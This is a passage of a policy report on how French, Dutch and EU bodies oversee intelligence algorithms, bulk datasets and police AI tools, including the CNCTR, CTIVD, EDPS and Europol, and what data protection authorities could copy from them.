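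To identify the person, the service needs a separate authorisation from the prime minister or a delegate, again after an opinion from the CNCTR. This limits how many people the services can identify and prevents a faulty algorithm from exposing large numbers of them. For example, if an algorithm wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of 50 million users, it would produce 500 false alerts. The service could look up all 500 people at once if it didn't need the separate authorisation. Because it does, the CNCTR would see the requests piling up and could ask what had gone wrong. The service must use the data it obtains within 60 days and then destroy it.

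If the CNCTR advises against starting or renewing an algorithm, the prime minister must wait for the Conseil d'État to rule, even in an urgent case. The law does not apply this rule to identifying people, so the government may be able to do that before a ruling if the case is urgent. The law also does not require anyone to inform the person later, although the EU Court required this in 2020. Someone who suspects surveillance can ask the CNCTR to check, but the commission will only reply that it has carried out the necessary checks.

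The CNCTR already had permanent, complete and direct access to the algorithms and to the data collected after an alert. The 2026 law extends this access to all the data the algorithms process. This could help the commission find out what an algorithm misses, but only while the algorithm is running, because the GIC immediately destroys any data not collected after an alert. The law adds the word "immediate" only for data collected after an alert. Jourda explains that this lets the commission consult that data from its own offices, so its staff may have to visit the GIC to see the rest.

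### Changes to an approved algorithm

The services must inform the CNCTR of every change to an algorithm or its parameters, and the CNCTR can respond with recommendations. The law does not say which changes need a new authorisation. In practice, the CNCTR and the services treat an update to a list of phone numbers as requiring only notice, a larger change as requiring a new opinion, and a new purpose as a new algorithm. Adding web addresses to an algorithm that has not used them before would also count as a new algorithm.

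The National Assembly wanted to write part of this into the law. Its version would have applied the longer deadlines for new algorithms to a renewal if the parameters had changed significantly. The Senate's law committee proposed deleting this rule, and it is not in the final law. Jourda argued that the existing practice worked, and that an algorithm for detecting cyberattacks would be useless if every new web address meant a 45-day wait. This is a good reason to exempt minor updates, but the Assembly's version already exempted them. Without the rule, a service can include a substantial change in a renewal request. The commission has seven days to examine the request, and the change can go ahead if the commission does not reply. The commission can insist on the full procedure, but only under an understanding with the services that either side could abandon.

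### Extensions since 2021 and the ruling of 2025

In 2015 the French Parliament allowed algorithms on a trial basis and only to prevent terrorism. It has extended their use several times:

- In July 2021 it made the technique permanent and allowed algorithms to use full web addresses.
- In July 2024 it added threats to national defence and foreign interference, until July 2028.
- In 2025 it added serious organised crime, as part of a law against drug trafficking.

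On 12 June 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws against the constitution, struck down the 2025 extension. Levain (2025) had written to the Council about the law on behalf of La Quadrature du Net in *Contribution extérieure sur la loi « visant à sortir la France du piège*. The Council's case law also allows it to examine existing provisions that a new law amends. It used this power to review the 2021 provisions on web addresses for the first time, almost four years after Parliament had introduced them, and struck them down as well.

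The Council's reasoning concerned web addresses. Unlike a list of phone calls, which does not reveal what people said, the address of a web search usually contains the words someone typed. Parliament had allowed algorithms to analyse these addresses for all users without limiting which ones they could process. The Council's official commentary, which Jourda quotes, adds that Parliament must set these limits itself and cannot leave the safeguards to the CNCTR's oversight alone.

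In August 2026 Parliament restored both measures with new limits. Algorithms may now use a web address only if it leads to content related to the threat, if there are serious reasons to think that the people behind a threat are using the content, or if the address has technical features that reveal a threat, such as those typical of a certain cyberattack. An opposition amendment published by the Assemblée nationale had objected that "serious reasons" leaves room for a very broad interpretation. Jourda's example of search queries that contain revealing keywords supports this objection, because a student writing a thesis on terrorism could type the same words.

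The extension to organised crime may conflict with EU law. The 2020 ruling allows automated analysis of everyone's data only against serious threats to national security. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (C-140/20), the Court held in 2022 that even particularly serious crime is not equivalent to such a threat. The French law covers trafficking offences that carry ten years in prison, whether or not they endanger the state, although the government could argue that some drug networks now do.

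From July 2029, algorithms may again be used only against terrorism, unless Parliament decides otherwise. The government must report on the other uses by January 2029, and the parliamentary intelligence delegation will receive a version of the report that presents the algorithms. The law also requires a report on foreign interference and defence by 1 July 2026, a deadline that had passed more than six weeks before the law was promulgated. Parliament had copied the date from the 2024 law.

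### Eight algorithms since 2017

According to Jourda, the GIC has put eight algorithms into service since 2017, and six were still running in May 2026. Her analysis gives no figures for refusals or alerts. The number of refusals would reveal little, because the CNCTR can have a bad design changed during the eighteen months before the formal request. The number of alerts would be more useful. Every renewal request must include it and assess how relevant the alerts were, so the commission can follow an algorithm's results, but the public cannot.

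The parliamentary intelligence delegation, whose report Jourda cites, considers the technique useful but says that not all the algorithms have produced the expected results. It thinks it is too early to draw conclusions, because calibrating an algorithm takes time. That argument is less convincing nine years after the first algorithm started, although changes in the law have also delayed new projects.

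The CNCTR's chair told Jourda that the commission was already at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse. Its other work is growing too. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026) reports that the commission gave 5,715 opinions on requests to collect data from computers in 2024, up from 2,418 in 2020, and another 14,316 on phone tapping. The summary of the CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) also notes the growing use of the most intrusive techniques. The commission has better access to the algorithms than to data collected from computers, although that technique is much more common. Its staff have to inspect this data on the services' premises, and for years the commission has asked to consult it remotely.

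The CNCTR argues that the algorithms are not mass surveillance, because the services cannot follow the activities of large numbers of identifiable people. This fairly describes what the services see, but the algorithms still process the data of everyone on the networks concerned, and the CNCTR itself calls the technique an exception to the principle of targeted surveillance.

### What a data protection authority could copy

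Data protection authorities can already examine police AI in advance under existing law. Article 28 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires police forces to consult the authority before they process personal data in a new filing system if the processing involves a high risk, particularly because of new technology. The authority has six weeks, extendable by a month, to give written advice, and it can use any of its other powers, including banning the processing. It can also publish a list of types of processing that always require consultation. If that list included analysis platforms and face search, the police would have to consult the authority before starting a project like VeRA.

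The authority could then use several parts of the French procedure. The most valuable is joining the design work early, because a police force can drop a database from a plan much more easily than from a finished system. But the authority may later be reluctant to criticise a system it helped design, as it may be with a product it has certified as a notified body.

The authority could also ask for a written list of parameters and require the police to report any departure from it. For a face search, the list would contain the software version, the match threshold, the collections searched and the groups of officers with access. This would work less well than in France, because the authority could learn little about a trained model from such a list. It would also need test results, ideally from an outside laboratory.

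The French practice of short first authorisations is easy to adapt. An authority cannot grant the police a two-month licence under Article 28, but it can advise them to begin with a limited trial and report the results. French renewal requests include the number of alerts and an assessment of their relevance. For police AI, the authority should also ask for the number of wrong alerts by group and for tests with known people.

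Separate approval for each identification would be hard to copy. British police forces and agencies run around 25,000 searches of the national photo database a month, or about 300,000 a year. That is about 21 times the number of opinions the CNCTR gave on phone tapping in 2024, and no data protection authority could examine that many. An authority could get part of the benefit by agreeing with the police on a maximum number of alerts. If a system exceeded the maximum, the police would have to stop using it until someone had found the cause.

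Some of the strongest French safeguards require legislation. Article 28 does not explicitly require the police to wait if the authority misses its deadline. In Germany, a plan to test a high-risk AI system under real conditions even counts as approved if the regulator does not respond within 30 days. France's rule for new algorithms is better because surveillance does not become easier to start when the regulator is busy. Only the legislature or the government could require a separate unit to run the software and withhold the data from investigators. This separation would suit database analysis for finding unknown suspects, but not ordinary searches in which a detective already has a name.

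The number of AI systems is also a reason not to require advance approval for all of them. The CNCTR is at its limit with six algorithms alongside its other work, while the Dutch police alone reported 23 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit in 2024. An authority should reserve full prior examination for systems that analyse large numbers of people who are not under suspicion, and leave translation and document-sorting tools to later checks.

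Careful examination cannot make up for a vague law. In 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the use of web addresses because Parliament had not said which ones the services could analyse, even though the CNCTR reviewed every algorithm and had access to its results. If a law merely permits "automated analysis", a data protection authority's approval of a police platform could likewise carry little weight in court.

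## Reviewing surveillance systems in use

Review in use is an independent check of a system already operating. The reviewer can examine stored data, logs and results, and find out whether staff still use the system as the approving body expected.

In France one commission reviews surveillance both before and after it takes place. The Netherlands divides this work between two bodies. The Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) checks many of the most intrusive measures before the intelligence services may take them, and the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) examines the services' work afterwards. The CTIVD therefore seldom has to find fault with its own approvals. It oversees the AIVD, the general intelligence and security service, and the MIVD, its military counterpart.

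### Four methods

A reviewer can sample cases and follow each one from the first request to the deletion of the data. If she draws the cases at random, she can estimate how common a fault is. If she picks cases where she expects trouble, the risk-based sample will contain more faults, but she cannot use it to estimate how common they are overall. For example, finding a fault in 6 out of 20 risky files does not mean that 30 per cent of all files have one.

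Log analysis compares the record of who consulted which data with another record. Suppose an analyst searches a restricted dataset on 5 March, but her team's permission expired on 28 February. The log entry looks like any other, so the reviewer notices the breach only if she compares it with the list of permissions as it stood on 5 March. She can also look for searches without a case number, or for an officer who looks up the same private person every week. A search with valid permission but a bad reason is harder to spot, and the reviewer may have to ask the analyst about it.

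A filter check searches stored data for records that a filter should have removed, such as messages between a lawyer and a client. Random sampling works badly for this: if 500 of the 5 million rows in a dataset are forbidden, a random sample of 1,000 rows will miss all of them about nine times out of ten. Searching for lawyers' phone numbers or the names of illnesses is more likely to succeed, although it finds only what the reviewer thought to look for. Searching stored data also cannot show whether the filter removes too much, so the reviewer would have to send test records through the filter and see which ones come out.

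A data-sharing alert automatically notifies the oversight body when a service passes a dataset to another agency or a foreign partner. The Danish bill on the intelligence service PET would introduce something similar for PET's direct connections to other authorities' systems. Dutch services must notify the CTIVD when a minister decides who may use a large dataset, and when they destroy certain datasets. The weakness of these duties is that someone in the service must first recognise that an event requires a notice.

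### The review of open-source search tools

Intelligence services use commercial tools for automated open-source intelligence (OSINT). These tools run one search, for instance on a name or phone number, across hundreds of sources at once and can display the results as a network of contacts. The sources include news sites and public social media pages. Vendors also add data they have compiled, such as leaked user data from social networks and phone locations collected through advertisements in apps. One such dataset may contain billions of data points.

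In *Automated OSINT* (2021), published in February 2022, the CTIVD examined whether the two services understood these tools and the origin of the data well enough to comply with the law on data processing. It interviewed staff, read internal policies and work instructions, and studied commercial products. The services confirmed that they had handed over everything relevant.

The committee concentrated on how the services bought the tools, because its exploratory work had suggested that they paid too little attention to the law at that stage. It did not examine how staff used the tools in individual cases, and the records would have limited any such review. Under Dutch law, staff need authorisation for a search if they can foresee that it will give a more or less complete picture of part of someone's private life. But the services did not always log ordinary open-source searches that found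 nothing, so the committee could not check whether staff had followed this rule.

Its answer to the main question was no. Before using the tools, the services had considered how useful they were and whether they might expose staff or operations, but had not properly weighed the intrusion on the people they searched for. They also had not assessed the reliability of the sources in advance, though staff did compare doubtful results with another source.

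The services' policies also contained loopholes. The AIVD assumed that a single search for a person's name never required authorisation, even though one search in such a tool can return a great deal about someone's life. The MIVD exempted "business information" about fighters. This exemption had no basis in law, and the MIVD removed it during the review. During the period under review, the MIVD used its power to systematically collect data on people with such a tool 73 times, and the AIVD did so once.

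The committee found no fault with how the services handled results. A staff member always wrote a report before the service took any measure against a person, as the ban on automated decisions requires.

The committee recommended that Parliament create a clearer legal basis for the tools and their sources, with sufficient safeguards, and that the services consider lawfulness when they choose a tool, preferably under a joint policy. The review supports the conclusion that the services had used the tools without the knowledge they needed to judge whether a search was proportionate. Because it covered the purchasing stage, it cannot show how many searches were unlawful.

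### The review of bulk datasets

A bulk dataset is a collection of data that can run to millions of rows, mostly about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will. Examples include a telecoms company's subscriber list, the vehicle register and airline passenger data. Staff mostly use them to look something up, such as the owner of a phone number, but they can also analyse them to find unknown threats.

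CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), adopted in June, examines whether the services handled bulk datasets lawfully after acquiring them. The committee had much better access than in the earlier review. Its investigators worked independently in the services' own systems, where they studied policies, overviews and requests for permission. They also questioned the services and followed a risk-based sample of datasets through every stage from technical preparation to destruction. The review did not cover how the services obtain datasets, what they pass to foreign partners, or data from bulk interception, which has its own, stricter rules.

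Dutch rules place each bulk dataset in one of three access regimes, depending on how much it intrudes on people's privacy. Under the standard regime, any staff member who needs a dataset for their work may use it. Under the restricted regime, a team needs permission, which lasts at most a year. The strictly restricted regime also requires a manager to approve the search terms.

The committee found that these controls did not always work. Staff had access to restricted and strictly restricted datasets without permission, or after their permission had ended, which was unlawful. The services discovered and reported most of these incidents themselves.

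The committee could see from the logs who had searched which data, but often could not establish whether that person had been entitled to do so at the time, because permission rules had changed, staff had moved between departments, and the earlier rules and staff positions could no longer be traced. The logs also did not distinguish between people who had only retrieved data and people who had then used it.

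Some departments did not apply the rules on bulk datasets at all. The services argued that these departments used the data only to support the services' work, for instance by improving models or applications. The committee found no legal exception for this and called the practice unlawful, although it accepted that few people had access to the data. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom infers in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* that the services appear to be training their own AI on people's data. That is a plausible reading of "improving models", but the committee did not specify which models it meant.

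The services had also missed deadlines for deciding whether to remove some datasets. At the MIVD, the committee found bulk data that nobody was managing and that had no valid end date. The committee could not determine which datasets the data belonged to. The MIVD destroyed the data during the review.

Other results were favourable. The committee searched a sample of datasets for data the services may not normally process, such as data on health, religion or race, and for confidential communication between lawyers and clients. It found no unlawful records. Because the committee chose the sample by risk, this is reassuring about the selected datasets but cannot be used to estimate a rate for the rest. The two services assessed the intrusiveness of datasets consistently, independently proposing the same regime when both assessed the same dataset. They reported fewer than 5 per cent of these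 decisions to the committee more than eight days late.

The committee also found that the law's safeguards do not match the sensitivity of the data. A service may use a dataset it obtains by hacking or through an agent for eighteen months. A minister can then extend the period by a year at a time, and the CTIVD can have the data destroyed if the extension is unlawful. In one case the CTIVD announced that it intended to do so, and the service withdrew its request. Datasets that a service buys or receives from another authority or a foreign partner face looser rules. The head of the service reviews them every one to three years, and the committee cannot make binding decisions about them. Yet the services placed these datasets in the restricted regimes more often, which means they tend to be more sensitive.

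The review ended with thirteen recommendations, an unusually high number for the committee. Among other things, the committee asked the services to repair access controls, keep a traceable history of permissions and record more precisely what each dataset contributes to an investigation. It advised the legislator to base the rules on how intrusive a dataset is, regardless of how the service obtained it.

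In *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (AIVD and MIVD, 2026), the responsible ministers accepted most of the CTIVD's recommendations wholly or partly, but refused to have the services draw up a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together. This refusal matters for AI because software can combine datasets that each reveal limited information. Software that joins a subscriber list, phone locations and a list of air passengers can show who travelled with whom and where they met. The CTIVD warned that AI could make bulk datasets both more useful and more intrusive.

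### Filters and AI

Two further reviews followed within three months. CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* examined the filters that the services apply to data from bulk interception. In some cases, the services may keep only metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, and not the content of a message. The committee could not tell whether they complied with this in practice. A filter check as described above would let a reviewer test this by searching the metadata store for message text. The committee also found that the services used terms inconsistently and that some checks on the filters were missing.

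In September the committee turned to AI and automated data analysis. According to CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), both services increasingly use these techniques to structure, filter and analyse data, and this use has grown faster than the rules, safeguards and staff knowledge that should accompany it. There is no central management or overview of the systems. The committee will discuss with the services how and by when they should report on their progress.

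This exploratory review examined how the services govern AI, so it does not show whether any particular system is accurate or lawful. The lack of an overview also leaves reviewers without a list of systems to sample. Joop's *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, an item on a Dutch opinion site, quotes the broadcaster NOS as reporting that without an overview the committee has difficulty judging whether the services follow the rules.

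### Faults that returned

The committee has reviewed the same two services for years, so a reader can compare its findings over time:

| Fault | Earlier finding | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules do not reach daily work | In 2020, turning law and policy into practice needed attention | Still insufficient for AI and automated analysis |
| Nobody has the full picture | Progress reports on the 2017 intelligence act criticised data management | No central control of bulk datasets and no central overview of AI systems |
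| Records are too thin for a review | Searches of open sources that found nothing were not always logged | Logs often cannot establish whether a user had permission |
| Safeguards come after the tool | No proper assessment of intrusion before staff used search tools | AI in use before the services had set up sufficient safeguards |
| Misapplied rules on bought or leaked data | Shortcomings in 2018 and 2024 | Some datasets counted as public without proof that they were |
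| Data kept too long | Bulk datasets destroyed after a complaint | Late reviews, and MIVD data without an end date |

The 2018 and 2024 findings on bought data come from *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by Interface, a European think tank on technology policy. Bits of Freedom, which made the complaint about old data, says the services had kept data on millions of people for far too long. According to CTIVD, the committee's complaints department published a decision in June 2022 on the destruction of the datasets.

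The comparisons of logging faults and storage periods are looser, because the two logging faults concern different systems and the rules on storage periods have changed since the complaint. The first row is the strongest, because the committee itself makes the comparison with its 2020 report.

The committee's reports have led to changes in the law, including rules on access to bulk datasets that it now considers adequate. The committee sees the main risks in how the services carry out those rules. In both detailed reviews, a service changed a policy or destroyed data before the committee had finished. Critics could still conclude that review does not work, since the services have heard much of this before. The committee also notes that the use of bulk datasets has grown considerably, so the services may have fixed some faults while creating new ones elsewhere.

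In its review of search tools, the committee defined conduct as unlawful if it breached legislation, case law or a recommendation that ministers had accepted from an earlier review. It used a weaker term, negligence, for defects in policies and procedures. The definition of unlawful conduct helps the committee deal with repeated faults, because a recommendation becomes a criterion for the next review once ministers accept it. By that definition, the services would not be acting unlawfully merely because they lack the decision framework that ministers refused in July 2026.

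In October 2026 the CTIVD and the TIB jointly criticised a bill to replace the intelligence act. They called it unbalanced because it would expand the services' powers and erode safeguards.

### Data that the services buy

A service can also buy data about people from companies, without interception or hacking. Much of this data comes from advertising. When an app displays an advertisement, companies may collect the phone's location and sell it. Interface reports that journalists obtained 3.6 billion such location points covering millions of people, including intelligence staff. At least three Hungarian intelligence services have reportedly used Webloc, a tool for analysing phone locations, since 2022.

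The think tank surveyed oversight practitioners from eleven democracies about this trade:

- All but one delegation said that nobody informs them when a service concludes a new contract.
- No delegation has a binding power to delay or block a contract, and several cannot review or change one either.
- Most said that their institution cannot report publicly on the extent of the services' access to bought data.
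- None had inspected or audited transfers of bought data to domestic or foreign partners, although most have the legal competence to examine data sharing.

Eleven delegations are a small group, and they described their own work. Self-reporting, if anything, makes the last result more credible, because an oversight body has little reason to understate what it has done. The result means that an improper transfer of bought data could go unnoticed for a long time in these eleven countries, though it does not prove that the services make such transfers.

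The one Norwegian example in the study shows that an oversight body can act without being told of contracts in advance. The EOS Committee concluded that the Norwegian Intelligence Service had acted unlawfully by buying metadata from companies without a clear legal basis. After repeated criticism, the defence ministry said it now applies the same procedural rules to such purchases as to openly available information. This remedy seems modest, since bought metadata can reveal much more than a newspaper article.

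Interface calls for rules that apply before a service signs a contract, and for a compulsory inventory that includes databases on a company's own servers. The inventory addresses a gap in ordinary log analysis, because the vendor may hold the only complete log when analysts search data that stays on its servers. The CTIVD noticed a similar problem in its review of search tools, where a buyer had little influence over a commercial product's logging.

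### Could a data protection authority do the same?

Suppose a data protection authority wanted to examine a police analysis platform in the way the CTIVD examined the bulk datasets. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. The police keep the same kinds of evidence as an intelligence service, mainly stored data and usage logs.
2. The authority can reach this evidence.
3. Its staff may see it.
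4. It can return often enough to find out whether a fault persists.
5. It can tell parliament and the public what it found.

Reviewers probably have better evidence in police work than in intelligence work. The logs that the Law Enforcement Directive requires must also allow a reviewer to establish the justification for consulting data. Police forces had until May 2023 to adapt older systems, or until May 2026 in exceptional cases. Even a complete log would not solve the problem the CTIVD met unless the force also keeps a history of permissions. An authority should therefore pick a few searches from the previous year and ask the force to prove that each user had permission that day. Many police investigations end in court, so the authority can also compare a link that the software suggested with what investigators later established, which intelligence reviewers usually cannot do.

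Access is less equal. The CTIVD can work in the services' systems on its own, whereas a data protection authority usually has to request records or arrange an inspection, and the force can see from each request what the authority is looking for. The Directive sets only a minimum, so a member state could give its authority a permanent connection for reading police logs. This would make unannounced checks easier but create another way for data to leak. Permanent access also does not make up for poor records, as the MIVD's unmanaged data showed.

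Security clearance matters less for inspecting the police than for inspecting intelligence services, because an inspector who samples searches in burglary cases will seldom come across state secrets. But if a police platform also contains intelligence material, a data protection authority with few cleared staff would depend on the intelligence oversight body.

The CTIVD's narrow remit is its greatest advantage. Since 2018 it has published at least sixteen reports that deal, wholly or partly, with how the same two services handle data. Some data protection authorities also have few police forces to review. Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands each have a single national force, and the authority of a German Land mostly deals with one state force. These authorities would struggle to match the CTIVD mainly because they also handle complaints about hospitals, shops and landlords, which can always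 seem more urgent. A small unit that works only on the police could return to the same systems every year. In England and Wales, which have 43 territorial forces, it would have to choose which of them to revisit.

A reviewer's familiarity with the agencies it oversees also carries risks. The Dutch rules did not make clear when the storage period ends for a dataset that a service keeps updating, so the committee agreed on an interpretation with the services. It chose the stricter reading, which counts the age of the whole dataset, and explained its choice publicly. A reviewer that settled such questions informally with the police and did not publish the result could end up defending a practice it should examine.

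Intelligence oversight bodies and data protection authorities both report to parliament. The CTIVD must submit an annual report, and its chair sent the 2025 report in April 2026 with CTIVD's *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2026). Article 49 of the Directive also requires data protection authorities to report annually. But Dutch ministers also send individual CTIVD reviews to parliament with their response, so members can see which recommendations the government refuses. Ministers do not automatically send parliament a response to a data protection authority's audit of a police force.

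Findings about the police should be easier to publish than findings about intelligence services. The CTIVD's bulk dataset review had no secret version or annex and included every unlawful act the committee had found. But it described the services' methods in general terms and did not state how many bulk datasets they hold or how many times staff had unauthorised access, so readers cannot tell whether "several" incidents occurred among dozens of datasets or thousands. A police regulator could normally publish such numbers without helping criminals, but the British data protection authority published only a summary of its face recognition audit in South Wales.

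Even if all five premises held, the argument would not show that an authority could judge a system's accuracy, because the CTIVD mainly examines whether the services act lawfully. Its bulk dataset review found no sign of improper algorithms, but the services had used the datasets it examined only for targeted lookups, so this finding is only weak evidence about software that searches for suspicious patterns. A data protection authority that copied the committee's methods could discover who had used a face search without permission, but not how often the software pointed to the wrong person. To learn that, it would also need tests with known people, like those the National Physical Laboratory carries out.

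Unlike an intelligence oversight body, a data protection authority can also investigate private companies. For this reason, Interface recommends that oversight bodies approach private-sector regulators. Austria's interior ministry, for example, has bought Tangles, an analysis tool with an add-on called Webloc, and the government declined to say whether Austrian law enforcement uses the location function. The data protection authority could ask the ministry for the contract and the logs. Where the GDPR applies to the companies involved, it could also ask them where the location data came from and whether the people concerned had agreed to its sale.

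## Making the state comply with a finding

Suppose the Austrian data protection authority obtained the interior ministry's logs and found that analysts had used location data that nobody had agreed to sell. The analysts could carry on until somebody made the ministry stop. To stop them itself, the authority would need corrective power, which is the legal ability to change what a supervised body does, for instance by ordering it to delete data. Investigative power only lets a supervisor find out what the body does, by demanding documents or entering its premises. Some authorities have wide investigative powers and almost no corrective ones.

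### The tools

| Tool | What the police must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Nothing, unless the law requires a reply | The police can accept it and never carry it out |
| Reprimand | Nothing, although the breach is now on record | The same practice can continue |
| Order to change or stop | Correct or end the practice by a deadline | The police can appeal, and legislators can change the law behind the order |
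| Fine | Pay | The money is public, and some countries exempt public bodies |
| Referral to a court | Whatever the court decides | It is slow, and the supervisor may have no right to sue |
| Report to parliament | Nothing, though ministers may have to answer questions | Members may lose interest |

Supervisors rely heavily on recommendations and sometimes close a file before the body they supervise has carried them all out. The EDPS made 32 recommendations after auditing Frontex in October 2022. Partly because Frontex was slow to act on them, the EDPS opened a formal investigation in 2024 into how the agency collects personal data when it interviews people at the border. In 2025 the EDPS sent Frontex a preliminary assessment of the suspected breaches. That November it closed the follow-up to the audit and left Frontex to complete the remaining security measures. It also closed its last two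 recommendations to the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, although the office had not carried out one of them and might therefore be breaking the law.

The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities a stricter procedure. If an authority finds that a face search product does not meet the requirements, Article 79 lets it set a deadline of at most 15 working days for correcting or withdrawing the product. If that fails, the authority can restrict or prohibit the product in its own country. It must then inform the Commission and the other member states, which can object. Authorities cannot use this procedure to enforce the high-risk requirements against a police system until those requirements apply.

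### What Article 47 guarantees

Article 47 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers investigative powers in paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 requires "effective corrective powers", such as the power to warn the police that a planned use of data would probably break the law, to order them to bring a use into line with the law (if necessary by deleting data), and to limit or ban a use. Under paragraph 5, the authority must also be able to report breaches to the judicial authorities and, where appropriate, take part in legal proceedings.

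Because paragraph 2 only gives examples, member states have some room to choose weaker tools. Germany's general data protection act lets the federal commissioner warn federal police bodies and lodge a formal objection with the ministry above them. The act on the Federal Criminal Police Office also lets the commissioner issue orders, but only after an objection and only to end a serious breach. An objection alone is probably not an effective corrective power, since the ministry can simply disagree.

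People affected by police data can also challenge a supervisor that has done too little. In Belgium, a man was denied a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. He asked the body that supervises police data to check his file, and it told him only that it had made the necessary checks. Agence Europe reported that the Court of Justice ruled in November 2023 (C-333/22) that such a decision is legally binding, so he can contest it in court.

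### Fines on public bodies

The Directive leaves penalties to national law. Article 99(8) of the AI Act likewise lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The GDPR gives member states the same choice, and their data protection laws show how differently they can use it:

- Germany exempts public authorities from fines, except where they compete with companies.
- Ireland allows fines of up to €1 million on public bodies that do not operate as businesses.
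- Sweden allows up to SEK 5 million for less serious breaches and SEK 10 million for serious ones, and applies the same limits to the police under its law on criminal data.

Governments can copy these rules for the AI Act or depart from them. Under Ireland's rule, the Data Protection Commission fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 in June 2025 for matching the faces of people who applied for a public services card. It also ordered the department to stop within nine months unless it could find a valid legal basis.

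A country's choice whether to exempt public bodies from fines matters most when a police force develops its own system. A company that sells a banned crime prediction tool risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A police force that built the same tool in a country that exempts public bodies would risk no fine, though the oversight authority could still order it to stop. For EU institutions, Article 100 of the AI Act caps fines at €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches. These fines go into the EU budget and may not disrupt the institution's work.

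### Europol's large datasets

The EDPS's dispute with Europol shows how a binding order can lose its effect without anyone overturning it. National police forces send Europol data from their investigations, sometimes the entire contents of seized devices. Under its 2016 regulation, Europol could keep data only about certain groups of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses, so its staff had to assign everyone in a dataset to one of these groups. They had not done this for some datasets, mainly because of their size (Riehle, 2022, *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*). If a suspect's seized phone contained their dentist's number, Europol might therefore keep the dentist's data for years without knowing who she was.

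The EDPS opened its inquiry in April 2019 (EDPS, 2022). In September 2020 it issued Europol an admonishment, which is similar to a reprimand. Europol took some measures but did not fully comply, so the EDPS notified it of an order on 3 January 2022 and made the order public a week later (EDPS, 2022). Under the order, Europol had six months to sort each new dataset and had to delete whatever it had not sorted by then. It had a year to deal with the data it already held.

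Europol never had to meet that one-year deadline. In June 2022 the European Parliament and the Council changed its regulation, giving Europol 18 months to sort a dataset, or up to three years in justified cases. Under certain conditions, transitional rules also let it keep using data it had received before the change. Agence Europe reported that the French government, which chaired the Council at the time, had prepared the way for this solution, and that member states considered the data crucial for their investigations. The agency's report describes the order as annulled. No court or authority formally annulled it, but the new law allowed much of what the order prohibited.

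In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul two of the transitional provisions. It argued that the provisions undermined its independence and legal certainty for the people concerned. The outcome depended on whether the EDPS could sue. Member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any EU law, while others normally have to show that the law concerns them directly and individually.

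The General Court dismissed the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) action as inadmissible in September 2023, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). eucrim's *General Court* lists some of the reasons: the EDPS kept all its tasks and powers, its order was an administrative decision that could not limit the legislator, and the new rules still left Europol some discretion over the data.

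The EDPS appealed, relying on a 1990 judgment (C-70/88) in which the Court of Justice let the European Parliament sue to defend its own prerogatives, although the treaty did not yet give it that right (Riehle, *AG*). In May 2025, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona sided with the EDPS in an advisory opinion, which does not bind the Court (*Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona*).

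On 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed the EDPS's appeal (C-698/23 P; CDE Universitat de València, 2026). According to *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (Baldari, 2026), the judges did not regard the EDPS as a constitutional body of the EU, so it had to show that the provisions it challenged directly affected its own legal position. The Court found that the EDPS had lost no powers.

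The digital rights campaigner Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, objects that the EDPS's actual complaint was that the change had made its earlier decision useless. This is a fair description of what happened, but an unelected supervisor that could sue over every law that made its work harder would have considerable say in legislation. The Court did not decide whether the 2022 rules were lawful, or whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights.

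In March 2026 Germany's Federal Administrative Court had similarly refused to let the data protection commissioner sue the BND. Both supervisors litigated for years without getting an answer to the underlying question.

### Later checks of Europol's AI tools

Europol also used some of its large datasets to build its first AI models. After police hacked the encrypted phone service EncroChat, Europol obtained more than 60 million message exchanges and planned seven machine learning models to reduce the number analysts had to read. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, an investigation based on released documents, reports that ten EDPS inspectors examined the project in September 2021. They found almost no documentation from when staff built the models, and no assessment of bias or statistical accuracy.

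Europol argued that it did not need to consult the EDPS in advance, so the EDPS opened the consultation on its own initiative. Europol paused development and never used the models. This was a success for the EDPS, though Europol also lacked a legal mandate to use such models in criminal investigations until the 2022 regulation.

In October 2023 Europol introduced EU Cares, which downloads reports of child sexual abuse images from an American clearing house, compares them with Europol's own data and forwards them to national police forces. It had sent 780,000 referrals by January 2025. The EDPS found that Europol had not fully assessed the risks of automating this work, where a mistake can make an innocent person a suspect in a child abuse case. Europol promised to mark doubtful data as unconfirmed and to improve how it removes withdrawn reports.

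Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports directly from the same clearing house in 2024 and considered 48.3 per cent of them irrelevant under criminal law. This shows how many weak leads the source data can contain, but it is not an error rate for Europol's system, which did not process these reports.

EDPS inspectors returned in July 2025 to examine, among other things, Europol's central face recognition system. The summary published by the EDPS (2026) reports no particular problem with the trained staff who review matches. The software was less satisfactory:

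- Every search returned 50 candidates, although the EDPS had recommended a match threshold, a limit on the number of candidates, or both.
- The logs contained neither the match scores nor the order in which the candidates appeared.
- By default, the system kept the last 250,000 log entries instead of those from the last three years.
- Europol was still generating leads with its old system, using pictures that did not meet its current quality standards.

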